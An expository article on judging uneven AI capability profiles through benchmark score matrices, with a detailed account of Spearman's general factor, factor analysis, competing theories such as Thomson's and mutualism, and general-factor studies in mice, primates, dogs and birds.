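# Evaluating uneven AI capability profiles without assuming a general factor

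## What a general factor is, and how it differs from an even set of abilities

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that summarises what a set of tests has in common across the people, animals or machines that took them. Psychologists introduced the idea to describe how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Most of us rely on this pattern without noticing, such as when we assume that someone who can do research mathematics can also read a chart.

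The assumption is usually safe for people. One reason, according to the mathematics professor Vatter in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, is that students reach advanced mathematics only by learning the foundations so thoroughly that they very rarely make basic mistakes. Large language models (LLMs) evidently get there another way. Vatter finds that they solve some problems that take people years of study to approach, yet make mistakes in basic logic.

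Charts are a good case because researchers have measured both halves of the inference on the same model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 80% on Riemann-bench, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the leaderboards on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested the same model on contour plots, where each line joins points of equal value. Only two lines were labelled with numbers, and the model had to say whether a marked point was higher or lower than its surroundings. When the number nearest the point belonged to the innermost labelled line around it, Opus 5.5 got 96% of the questions right. The researchers then moved each number along its line so that the nearest one belonged to the next labelled line out. Accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. Two of the researchers got 107 of 108 right on a blind sample of the study's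 questions.

GPT-6 Astra shows a similar split. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and a new theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked the model what people infer at a glance from photographs and video clips, such as why a man stops running after a bus. It answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1% for twenty human annotators.

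Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Guo and colleagues kept a question only if reviewers agreed unanimously on the answer, and they threw out about 85% of the drafts, which favours questions that people find easy. AI also does well on some puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The examples therefore show that large gaps exist, but not how common they are. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick recalls coining the term "jagged frontier" with co-authors in 2023 for this mixture of very good and very bad work, which doesn't follow human intuitions about difficulty.

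### Tests, subjects and the score matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical one, made of 100 charts from professional practice, each with a question that a practitioner wrote and three other experts checked. A model is given the chart and the question but no tools, and tries each question 20 times. Its score is the share of the 2,000 attempts that pass. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model failed it, so a low score partly reflects this selection.

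A battery is a set of different tests given to the same subjects. A subject can be a person, an animal, a species, an AI model, or one configuration of a model. For AI, the configuration is often the right choice because it can change the score substantially. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserves its reasoning between requests. On Chartography, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 increased its score from 14.1% to 29.6%. If a profile combines scores on different tests from different configurations, it doesn't describe any single subject that was tested.

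The results of a battery form a score matrix, with one row for each subject and one column for each test. Surge AI's leaderboards yield a small one for three models, all at their maximum effort setting (scores in per cent):

| Model | Research mathematics | Professional charts | Healthcare work | Finance work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2 | 45.0 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.6 | 71.0 | 28.4 | 37.3 |
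| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0 | 66.3 | 48.3 | 42.5 |

In a table of test scores, each row is one subject's profile, and each column shows how subjects differ on one test. Comparing two columns shows whether subjects who do well on one test also do well on the other.

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman calculated the correlations between six measures of boys at a preparatory school: their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their ability to tell two musical tones apart, and a ranking of their musical talent. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relation. All fifteen correlations between pairs of measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 between tone discrimination and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, a positive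 manifold.

Spearman concluded that every branch of intellectual activity draws on one common function, to differing degrees, and that each also has something specific to itself. The general factor is the statistical counterpart of that common function. An analyst can calculate it from the correlations between test scores whether or not a single mental power lies behind them. In test batteries given to people, it usually accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between individuals. The rest comes from abilities that only some of the tests share, factors specific to one test, and measurement error.

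Even among people, one ability only loosely predicts another. In Spearman's table, music correlates with classics at 0.63. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 40 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from standing high intellectually. He saw no conflict with his rule, since a correlation is only "a limited and precisely measured tendency".

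The main alternative to a common function is a collection of modules, which are specialized abilities that each handle one kind of problem and can vary independently of the others. A bird with an excellent module for remembering where it hid food might be mediocre at everything else. A positive manifold can still appear among modules, though, because an outside influence such as health or schooling may improve many of them together.

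### Correlation across subjects and evenness within one

People often run together two questions about a score matrix. One is whether abilities correlate across a population, and the evaluator answers it by comparing columns. The other is whether a single system's profile is even, and for that the evaluator reads along a row and compares it with some reference, usually human performance. Neither answer fixes the other, as two invented groups of models show:

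| Group | Model | Coding | Visual puzzles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| First | B | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| First | C | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Second | D | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Second | E | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| Second | F | 49 | 51 | 2 |
| Second | G | 49 | 49 | 0 |

In the first group, the correlation between coding and puzzles is exactly 1, so a model's puzzle score can be predicted perfectly from its coding score. But every model in the group is far better at coding than at puzzles, and the best model has the widest gap. In the second group, each of the four models is nearly as good at one as at the other, and the correlation is zero.

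The arithmetic explains why. The usual formula for a correlation between scores x and y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns. Each score enters only as a distance from its own column's average. In the first group the averages are 80 and 15. The distances are −20, 0 and 20 for coding and −5, 0 and 5 for puzzles, so the top of the fraction is 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, the bottom is √(800 × 50) = 200, and r = 1. The 65 points that separate the two averages have dropped out before the calculation starts. Anyone could add 40 points to every puzzle score, which would shrink all the gaps, and r would stay where it was. In the second group every distance is 1 or −1, the four products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and they cancel.

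Unevenness is also hard to judge because percentages on different tests aren't equivalent. Calling model C uneven assumes that people would do about equally well on both tests. If skilled people scored 100 on coding and 20 on these puzzles, model C would match them exactly, and its profile would be even by human standards. Whether a profile counts as uneven can depend on the reference used for comparison, so a claim of unevenness needs to state that reference.

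Guo and colleagues tested 25 models on four kinds of visual inference, including inferences about time and cause and inferences about social situations. Based on the published results, scores on these two kinds correlate at about 0.85 across the models. The models' profiles were still uneven, and social questions were the weakest of the four kinds for 21 of them. People also did worse on social questions, scoring 89.1% against 97.0% for time and cause, so some of the models' dip is due to the questions themselves.

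A correlation can also vary a great deal with the population measured. Spearman knew of one comparable set of figures, from students at Columbia University, in which the correlations were lower. He thought this was because the students chose subjects that suited their plans and divided their effort accordingly, and he argued that natural correlations should be sought among schoolchildren who all take every subject.

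The three models from Surge AI's leaderboards are an extreme case of a selected population. Across them, research mathematics scores correlate negatively with scores on each of the other three tests, and the negative correlation with healthcare work is almost perfect. This is not evidence that mathematical ability impairs healthcare work, because three models are far too few to estimate a correlation. The three mathematics scores also lie within 3.2 points of one another, so a few different answers could reverse their order.

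Tests that almost every subject fails are just as uninformative. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, set 85 problems that require repeated looking, such as tracing a rope through a tangle. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, solved nine, and Claude Fable 5, which they describe as topping most reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved three. Three people averaged 96.1%. That profile is very uneven by human standards, but it is poor evidence about correlation because a test on which all the models score near zero hardly ranks them.

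### From tested abilities to an untested one

An evaluator usually wants to know what score to expect from a system on a test it has not taken, given its scores on other tests. Suppose a new model joins the first invented group and scores 90 on coding. The other three models show a perfect positive correlation between coding and puzzle scores, and their pattern predicts that the new model will score only 17.5 on puzzles. That prediction should be good if the new model resembles the old ones. It would be badly wrong to assume, as we might with a person, that a model this strong at coding must also be strong at puzzles.

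If a model joins the second group with a coding score of 51, its puzzle score is also easy to predict, even though the correlation is zero. The best guess is the group average of 50, which is within one point of the puzzle score for all four models in the table. The correlation, r, measures how much using the coding score improves on guessing the group average. The size of the remaining error also depends on how widely the puzzle scores vary.

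Both predictions require other models' scores on the puzzle test. Prediction is harder when no model has taken the test, because the evaluator has no average score to start from. Strong correlations among the existing tests make it plausible that the better models will again score higher, but they don't indicate how well any model will do. When Garre and colleagues released their benchmark, leading models were scoring 80 to 90% on older chart tests, and the best configuration scored 45.0% on the new one. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 71%.

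Even the ranking of models may not carry over from one set of questions to another. Across the twelve open and GPT models that Kawakatsu and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between accuracy with the helpful label placement and accuracy with the misleading one was −0.23, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The two sets of questions used the same plots and wording, and a person who could answer one set could answer the other. If scores can fail to transfer across such a small change, evaluators need some basis other than the human pattern for inferring a model's untested abilities from its tested ones.

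## How test scores yield a general factor, and what could produce one

Analysts extract a general factor from a score matrix by a fixed series of calculations. Spearman's six school measures provide an example small enough to follow in full.

### From scores to a first component

The analyst first puts every test on the same scale. She subtracts the test's average from each score, then divides the result by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every column of the matrix now has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This step removes the original averages, and with them any sign of how even a profile is.

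Next she correlates every pair of columns and sets out the results in a square table called the correlation matrix. Spearman's looks like this:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Tones | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
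| Tones | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1 |

She then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from subject to subject, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its weights form an eigenvector of the matrix R, a list of numbers v for which Rv = λv, so multiplying v by R scales it by λ without changing its direction. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the weighted sum. Each later component is the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as tests.

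Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of k tests add up to k. Dividing the largest by k gives the first-component share. For Spearman's table, the largest eigenvalue is 4.10, so the share is 4.10/6, or 68 per cent.

It is easier to see what drives this number when all k tests correlate at the same value r. Each row of the matrix then holds a single 1 and k − 1 copies of r. Multiplying the matrix by a column of ones gives 1 + (k − 1)r in every position, so equal weights form an eigenvector, and for positive r theirs is the largest eigenvalue:

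λ₁ = 1 + (k − 1)r

The other k − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. Five tests that correlate at 0.5 therefore have one eigenvalue of 3 and four of 0.5, and the first-component share is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

Dividing by k and rearranging gives a share of r + (1 − r)/k. The (1 − r)/k term shrinks as the battery grows, so the share falls towards the correlation r. At r = 0.5, two tests give 75 per cent and fifty tests give 51 per cent. Five unrelated tests still give 20 per cent. Anyone comparing shares between batteries needs to know how many tests each contained.

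### How many dimensions to keep

The analyst must then decide which components reflect real structure and which are noise. Kaiser's rule is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, because each captures more variance than a single test does. In Spearman's table, only the first component has an eigenvalue above 1.

Kaiser's rule is lenient because the average eigenvalue is always 1, so at least one must exceed 1 unless every correlation in the sample is exactly zero. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) simulated 1,000 people with 16 unrelated abilities. The eigenvalues still ranged from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the rule would have kept several dimensions even though the population had none.

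Horn's parallel analysis deals with this problem by measuring how large eigenvalues get by chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies a version of it to AI benchmarks, randomly shuffling each test's column of scores separately and recalculating the eigenvalues. This keeps the same set of scores for each test but breaks any link between tests. After many shuffles, the analyst keeps a component only if its real eigenvalue is larger than the shuffled data usually produce. The check matters most with few subjects, since chance correlations are then large.

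Finally she reads the loadings, which are the correlations between each test and the component. Each loading is the test's weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. In Spearman's data, the loadings run from 0.94 for classics to 0.72 for music. Any matrix of entirely positive correlations (a positive manifold) gives a first component with entirely positive loadings, so finding that all six are positive adds no new information.

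### Components, factors and hierarchies

Principal component analysis summarises all the variation in the scores, including measurement error and whatever is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis tries to explain only what the tests share. With a single factor g, it treats each standardised score as

score on test i = lᵢ × g + eᵢ

where lᵢ is the loading and eᵢ is a remainder unrelated to g or to the other remainders. It follows that two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings, lᵢ × lⱼ. A one-factor fit to Spearman's table gives loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.88 for French. Their product is 0.84, and the observed correlation is 0.83.

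The two methods give different percentages for the same data. In the example of five tests at r = 0.5, every factor loading is √0.5, so the factor explains 50 per cent of the variance, while the first component explains 60 per cent. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) used both methods in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, on seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The average correlation was 0.232. The equal-correlation formula gives a first-component share of 34 per cent for that average, and the actual share was 35.8 per cent. A general factor explained 26.5 per cent.

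A single factor often fits badly when a battery contains several tests of the same kind. Two vocabulary tests, for example, will usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g imply, because both also draw on verbal ability. A hierarchical model adds a layer of group factors, such as verbal ability or processing speed, between g and the tests. In this model g affects a test only through its group factor, so the test's loading on g is the product of two loadings. If verbal ability loads on g at 0.8 and vocabulary loads on verbal ability at 0.9, vocabulary's loading on g is 0.72. A bifactor model instead connects g directly to every test, and each group factor accounts for what its tests share beyond g.

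Both models help researchers avoid mistaking a narrower ability for general ability when the test battery is unbalanced. If eight out of ten tests are verbal, the first component is weighted heavily towards verbal ability, whereas a model with group factors can separate verbal ability from general ability.

Whether we compare group factors or individual tests also affects which abilities look most general. *More Than "Just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) notes that in human test data, the group factor for abstract reasoning is often almost indistinguishable from g, yet individual tests of vocabulary and knowledge tend to have higher g loadings than individual reasoning tests. Arithmetically, this is because a test's g loading is its loading on its group factor multiplied by that factor's loading on g, and knowledge tests load more strongly on their group factor than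 reasoning tests do on theirs. Researchers disagree about why knowledge tests do so.

### A summary or a cause

Everything described so far yields only a statistical general factor. A causal one would be something in each person, such as the speed of nerve signals, that raises or lowers all their scores. Van der Maas and colleagues call the statistical factor psychometric g and the causal one psychological g. They regard the first as well established and the second as controversial.

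Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, distinguish reflective from formative factors by the direction of causation. A reflective factor causes performance on the tests. A formative factor results from that performance, just as a cost-of-living index results from prices and does not cause them.

Spearman thought the correlations themselves were evidence of a common cause. If one factor produces them all, any two columns of the matrix should be proportional, apart from the diagonal. His own table comes close to this pattern. The correlations of classics with the other four measures are 1.02 to 1.16 times those of French. He later suggested that the common cause was a kind of mental energy. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen and others have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain.

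### Many small elements that tests share

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that proportional columns prove less than Spearman believed. He used dice to keep psychology out of the argument. Each die stood for one independent element, and a test score was the total of the dice belonging to that test. Of the 145 dice in his ten tests, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards between two and five, so no die was common to all ten.

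Thomson and his students threw the full set of dice 36 times, as if testing 36 boys. He then applied Spearman's criterion, on which a perfect single-factor pattern scores 1. The four pairs of columns that qualified averaged 1.04. The correlations expected from his dice differed by only 0.016 on average from those expected from a matching design with a real general factor. He estimated that an experimenter would need more than 1,000 subjects to begin to tell the two designs apart.

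Thomson had chosen which dice overlapped, but a later version of his theory leaves the overlap to chance. Suppose a mind contains N independent elements, each with a variance of 1 across people. One test draws at random on a share p of them, another draws on a share q, and a score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. The variances of the two scores are pN and qN. Their covariance is the number of elements that both tests use. On average a share q of the first test's pN elements also belong to the second, which makes pqN. So the expected correlation is

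r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

If every test draws on half the elements, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Five such tests have a first eigenvalue of 3, so the first component explains 60 per cent of the variance, as before, although nobody in this population has a general ability.

About one in 32 elements will count towards all five tests by chance. Removing them lowers the correlation to 0.47 and the share to 57 per cent, so they contribute very little to the result.

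In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) raises a stronger objection. He argues that Thomson assumed what he meant to explain, because the square root of pq is the product of two factor loadings, the square root of p and the square root of q. A shared element makes two tests correlate only if it helps on both, and in Tredoux's view, elements that can help on any test are just general ability divided into parts. He adds that the theory doesn't explain why some tests draw on more elements than others, or how a mind would coordinate thousands of them on a problem whose steps depend on one another.

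Tredoux is right about the algebra. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013), which defends a modern version of Thomson's model, also calls it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. But the two models describe people differently. Under Thomson's, two people with the same total may have few strengths in common, and one element can change while the others stay the same. Calling the total "general ability" wouldn't make the elements change together.

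Jensen and the British psychologist Hans Eysenck raised more empirical objections, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although a narrow test should use few elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, even though losing shared elements should harm many abilities at once.

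### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism partly to avoid these difficulties. In their theory, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each one helps others to develop. Better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

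dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summing over every j other than i

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the ceiling the ability would reach without help from the others, which the researchers attribute mainly to biological limits. Mᵢⱼ is the help ability i gets from ability j. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears its ceiling, and the second adds the help from the other abilities.

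Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. In the main simulation there were 16 abilities, every M was 0.05, and each person's 16 ceilings were independent random draws. Solving the equations for that case gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2S) / 1.05

where S is the sum of the person's 16 ceilings. Everyone's abilities thus contain a common term, 0.2S, which is enough to make every pair correlate at 0.51. The simulated correlations were indeed close to 0.5, and a single-factor model fitted them well.

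S behaves statistically like a general factor, but it is only a total. One person may have a high S because of exceptional resources for memory, another because of exceptional resources for language, and a third because none of their resources is especially low. If g were a common cause, by contrast, people with equal g scores would have the same amount of the same thing.

The result holds under a range of assumptions. The positive manifold remained when about a fifth of the interactions were harmful instead of helpful. When abilities helped others in their own group more (0.08) than those outside it (0.02), the simulation produced four group factors with a general factor above them, much like the factors found in real test data.

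Mutualism can also explain how brain damage can remove one ability and spare another that correlates with it. The two may correlate because one supported the other in childhood, even if an adult no longer needs the first to use the second. But a model of sixteen abilities has 240 pairwise effects, and it could fit almost anything if all of them could be chosen freely. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that experiments could fix many of the values, and that their main simulation needed only one.

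### Shared executive processes

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, returns to Thomson's idea but specifies which elements the tests share. Some are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a habitual response, which people use on problems of every kind. Others serve a single domain, such as verbal or spatial problems. There are several executive processes, and none is necessary for every item on every test.

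The theory also replaces Thomson's simple addition. Within a domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one, but strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. In the version that Conway and colleagues simulated, the chance of solving an item is a product:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θg − bg)) × 1/(1 + e^−(θs − bs))

The θs are the person's executive and domain-specific abilities, and the bs are the item's difficulty on each. Suppose someone's spatial ability is 4 units above what a puzzle demands, while their executive ability only equals the demand. The spatial term is 0.98 and the executive term is 0.50, so the chance of success is their product, 0.49. More spatial ability cannot raise it above 0.50. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck on many different tests, which is why the theory attributes much of the positive manifold to them.

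In the simulation, each of 1,000 imaginary people had 200 uncorrelated processes, 50 of them executive and 50 each for verbal, spatial and abstract reasoning. An average verbal or spatial item used 6 executive processes and 14 from its own domain, while an average reasoning item used 14 executive processes and 6 from its own domain. Nine tests made of these items produced three group factors and a general factor (g) above them, with reasoning the most closely tied to g. The theory therefore accounts for the hierarchy that Thomson's model left out. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and that no general ability underlies it.

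In the simulation, separate tests of three executive functions each explained a part of g that the others didn't, but when Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies of 243, 234 and 945 people, they found that only one executive function did so. They largely attribute this to the methods of those studies, since tasks meant to isolate one executive process rarely do. They may be right, but for now the simulation shows only that the theory could work. The prediction that would distinguish it from an explanation based on a single attention ability remains unconfirmed.

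### Evidence beyond the correlations

All four explanations can reproduce the same correlation matrix, so choosing between them requires other evidence. The most direct evidence would come from an intervention. If g is a single cause, raising it by one standard deviation should raise each test score by that test's loading, so the tests with the highest loadings should gain most.

Average IQ scores rose by about one standard deviation per generation during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the gains differed between subtests and that the positive manifold seems to have changed. A rise in one common cause would not be expected to change the pattern of correlations, so something else must have contributed to the gains. A common cause could still account for differences between people born in the same year.

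Training studies are hard to interpret. If people practise a memory task and improve at nothing else, a defender of a common cause can say that the training improved a specific skill without improving g. Mutualism also allows this result, because abilities settle at the same level wherever they start, so a temporary boost fades if the ceilings don't change. Even a permanent rise in one ability's ceiling has only a small effect on the others. In the 16-ability example, each of them gains a sixth as much as the ability whose ceiling rose. Thomson's model implies immediate gains on every test that uses the trained element and none on the rest. Under process overlap theory, a better spatial process should help only with spatial items, while a better executive process should help wherever it had been limiting performance.

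A more telling study would produce a lasting improvement in one narrow ability in early childhood and then track the children's other abilities for years. If mutualism is right, those other abilities should slowly benefit. They should not benefit if a separate common cause produces the correlations, unless the treatment also affected that cause.

In Nancy Bayley's 1949 study, test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18, but by ages 11 to 18 the correlations were high. Mutualism predicts this pattern, because early scores depend on starting levels and growth rates, while later ones depend on the abilities' ceilings and how much the abilities help each other. The evidence is weaker than it seems, since tests for infants may measure different things from later tests. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that a strong general factor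 among infants would count against the theory.

Genetic studies can test whether individual variants affect all abilities or only some. A variant that works through a common cause should affect every test in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor. De la Fuente and colleagues found positive genetic correlations between all seven of their tests. A genetic general factor explained 58 per cent of the genetic variance on average, ranging from 9 per cent for reaction time to 95 per cent for a task that requires switching between numbers and letters. They linked 30 regions of the genome to this factor, and only three departed significantly from the proportional pattern.

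Those results fit a common cause well, but they don't establish one. A genetic variant could affect many separate elements at once, or affect one ability that then helps others to grow. De la Fuente and colleagues say their findings can't determine what causes the positive manifold. Genetic evidence does weaken the case for mutualism somewhat. Tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. To reproduce this, van der Maas and colleagues had to let the genetic influences on different abilities' ceilings correlate slightly (between 0.01 and 0.09). They concede that such correlations undermine the idea of the model, which was to do without any common source.

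Those who defend a causal general ability also cite the consistency of the general factor across test batteries. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently constructed batteries correlated above 0.95, as one would expect if all the batteries measured the same thing. But batteries that sample many independent elements would also agree closely. If two batteries each contain twenty tests, and each test draws on a random half of Thomson's elements, the batteries' total scores correlate at 0.95.

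Their other main argument is that g predicts school results, job performance and even health. Tredoux complains that Thomson never dealt with this, and he sees no reason to prefer many hypothetical elements to a single hypothetical factor. A sum of many useful abilities would also predict success, so prediction doesn't show which explanation is right. Tredoux's second objection is stronger, at least until someone identifies the elements, but no one has identified the single cause either. Speed, working memory and brain size all correlate with g, but none is generally accepted as what g is. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults.

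Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. They also think a full account may need parts of several theories, since some processes probably matter much more than others, abilities help each other, and tests overlap. They don't object to using g as an index for prediction. Such an index can forecast scores among people like those already tested, whatever produced the correlations. But a teacher can't use it to determine whether improving one ability will improve the others, and it may stop working in a population whose abilities developed differently.

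## Test batteries given to individual animals

Researchers can test animals to look for a general factor in populations whose abilities developed differently from ours. They can also control an animal's life more closely than a person's by choosing its parents, raising it in the same conditions as the other subjects, and deciding what it learns before testing.

A typical study gives several tasks to many individuals of one species and reports how much of the variation a first component or general factor explains. If the tasks were unrelated, a first component would explain 33 per cent of the variation in three tasks but only 8 per cent in thirteen, according to the equal-correlation formula.

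### Mice

In 2003 the psychologist Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks: fear conditioning, avoiding an unsafe place, finding their way by keeping track of their own movements, telling odours apart, and navigating a space. All the correlations between tasks were positive. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later paper from the same laboratory, a single factor explained 38 per cent of the differences between the animals. The average correlation was only 0.22, which the formula converts to 38 per cent for five tasks.

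*Assessing Reliability, Heritability and General Cognitive Ability* (Galsworthy, Paya-Cano and colleagues, 2005) reports two larger studies. In the first, 84 mice of both sexes explored a T-shaped maze, dug through sawdust or pulled out a cardboard plug to reach a dark box, swam to a hidden platform, and waded through cold water past barriers. With one score from each of these four arenas, the general factor explained 41 per cent of the variance. This fell to 36 per cent when the researchers removed sex differences from the scores.

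The second study tested 167 males and added three arenas, including one where a mouse had to pull the plunger out of a syringe to get chocolate. The general factor's share of the variance fell from 36 per cent to 23 per cent, but much of that drop comes from the extra tasks. If all the scores correlated equally, 36 per cent from four tasks would imply an average correlation of 0.15, and 23 per cent from seven would imply 0.10. The males were pairs of brothers, and the brothers' general factor scores correlated at about 0.2. Galsworthy and colleagues conclude that genes account for at most about 40 per cent of the variation in the factor.

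### Monkeys and apes

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier to get food. In another, it found food behind the same screen five times and then watched the experimenter put the food behind a different one. The tasks' loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. The average of the squared loadings shows that the factor explains about 13 per cent of the variance, far less than in human batteries.

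The eleven positive loadings aren't evidence of a general factor, because the statistical model defines a loading as the square root of a share of variance, which can't be negative. A better test used the tamarins' estimated general ability to predict which of two tamarins would do better on a task. The predictions were right in 64.5 per cent of comparisons. That figure is inflated because the estimates came from the same scores they were predicting, so Banerjee and colleagues repeated the exercise 10,000 times with random scores. Only about 2 per cent of these runs had a higher success rate. There is probably some shared variation among the tamarins, but not much.

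The largest ape studies used a battery of 15 tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed to compare apes with children aged two and a half. It covers physical problems, such as finding hidden food and using tools, and social ones. In 2010 the team reanalysed the individual scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. *A Modular Mind?* notes that one factor wasn't enough to account for the chimpanzees' performance. According to *Comparative psychometrics* (Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues, 2018), both species had a separate factor for spatial tasks. The children had two more, one for social tasks and one for tools and numbers, while the chimpanzees had a single further factor that mixed social and physical tasks.

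When William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the 15 tasks to another 99 chimpanzees in 2014, the spatial tasks again grouped together, but the tool and social tasks now formed separate groups. The researchers also found a heritable general factor. *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2023) puts that factor's share of the variance at 19 per cent, which implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.12.

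The two chimpanzee studies conflict less than they seem to. Herrmann and colleagues tested whether one factor was sufficient, while Hopkins and colleagues used principal component analysis, which always yields a first component. A weak general factor with narrower groupings beneath it could produce both results. Völter and colleagues add that the battery was designed to compare species, not individuals. Tasks built for that purpose may give each animal too few trials to rank it accurately.

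### Dogs and birds

Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams reported a general factor in dogs in 2016. Woodley of Menie and colleagues list it alongside results for seven bird species:

| Species | Animals | Share explained (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic dog | 65 | 17.0 |
| Satin bowerbird | 20 | 27.5 |
| Swamp sparrow | 20 | 31.4 |
| Pheasant | 31 | 32.5 |
| New Zealand robin | 16 | 34.5 |
| Song sparrow | 41 | 38.5 |
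| Spotted bowerbird | 11 | 44.1 |
| Australian magpie | 46 | 64.6 |

The pheasant figure shows why the bird figures need careful interpretation, even though several would be respectable for a human battery. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave 31 young pheasants nine tasks, including learning which colour marked a food well, remembering where food was, and catching a mealworm attached to the hand of a clock. Using parallel analysis, they found no significant factor among the nine tasks.

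The researchers then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks. Fourteen sets produced a significant factor, which explained between 28 and 35 per cent of the variance. The 32.5 per cent in the table is the average of those fourteen and excludes the other seventy. Researchers who had run only one of those fourteen sets would have reported general intelligence in pheasants. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about four significant sets on average. But the sets share most of their tasks, so their results tend to agree, and fourteen is not strong evidence of a real factor.

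### The average of 555 correlations

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, argue that animal research has relied too heavily on extracting components and factors, which can give spurious results when done incorrectly. They instead combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks in a meta-analysis. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

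A correlation of 0.185 means that performance on one task accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation on another. This is consistent with the larger percentages in the earlier studies. In a battery of seven tasks, the equal-correlation formula converts 0.185 into a first-component share of 30 per cent, which is also the average that Woodley of Menie and colleagues calculated for 12 species, mostly from the same collection of studies. The 30 per cent sounds more impressive largely because animal batteries are small. If the seven tasks had nothing in common, the first-component share would still be about half as large.

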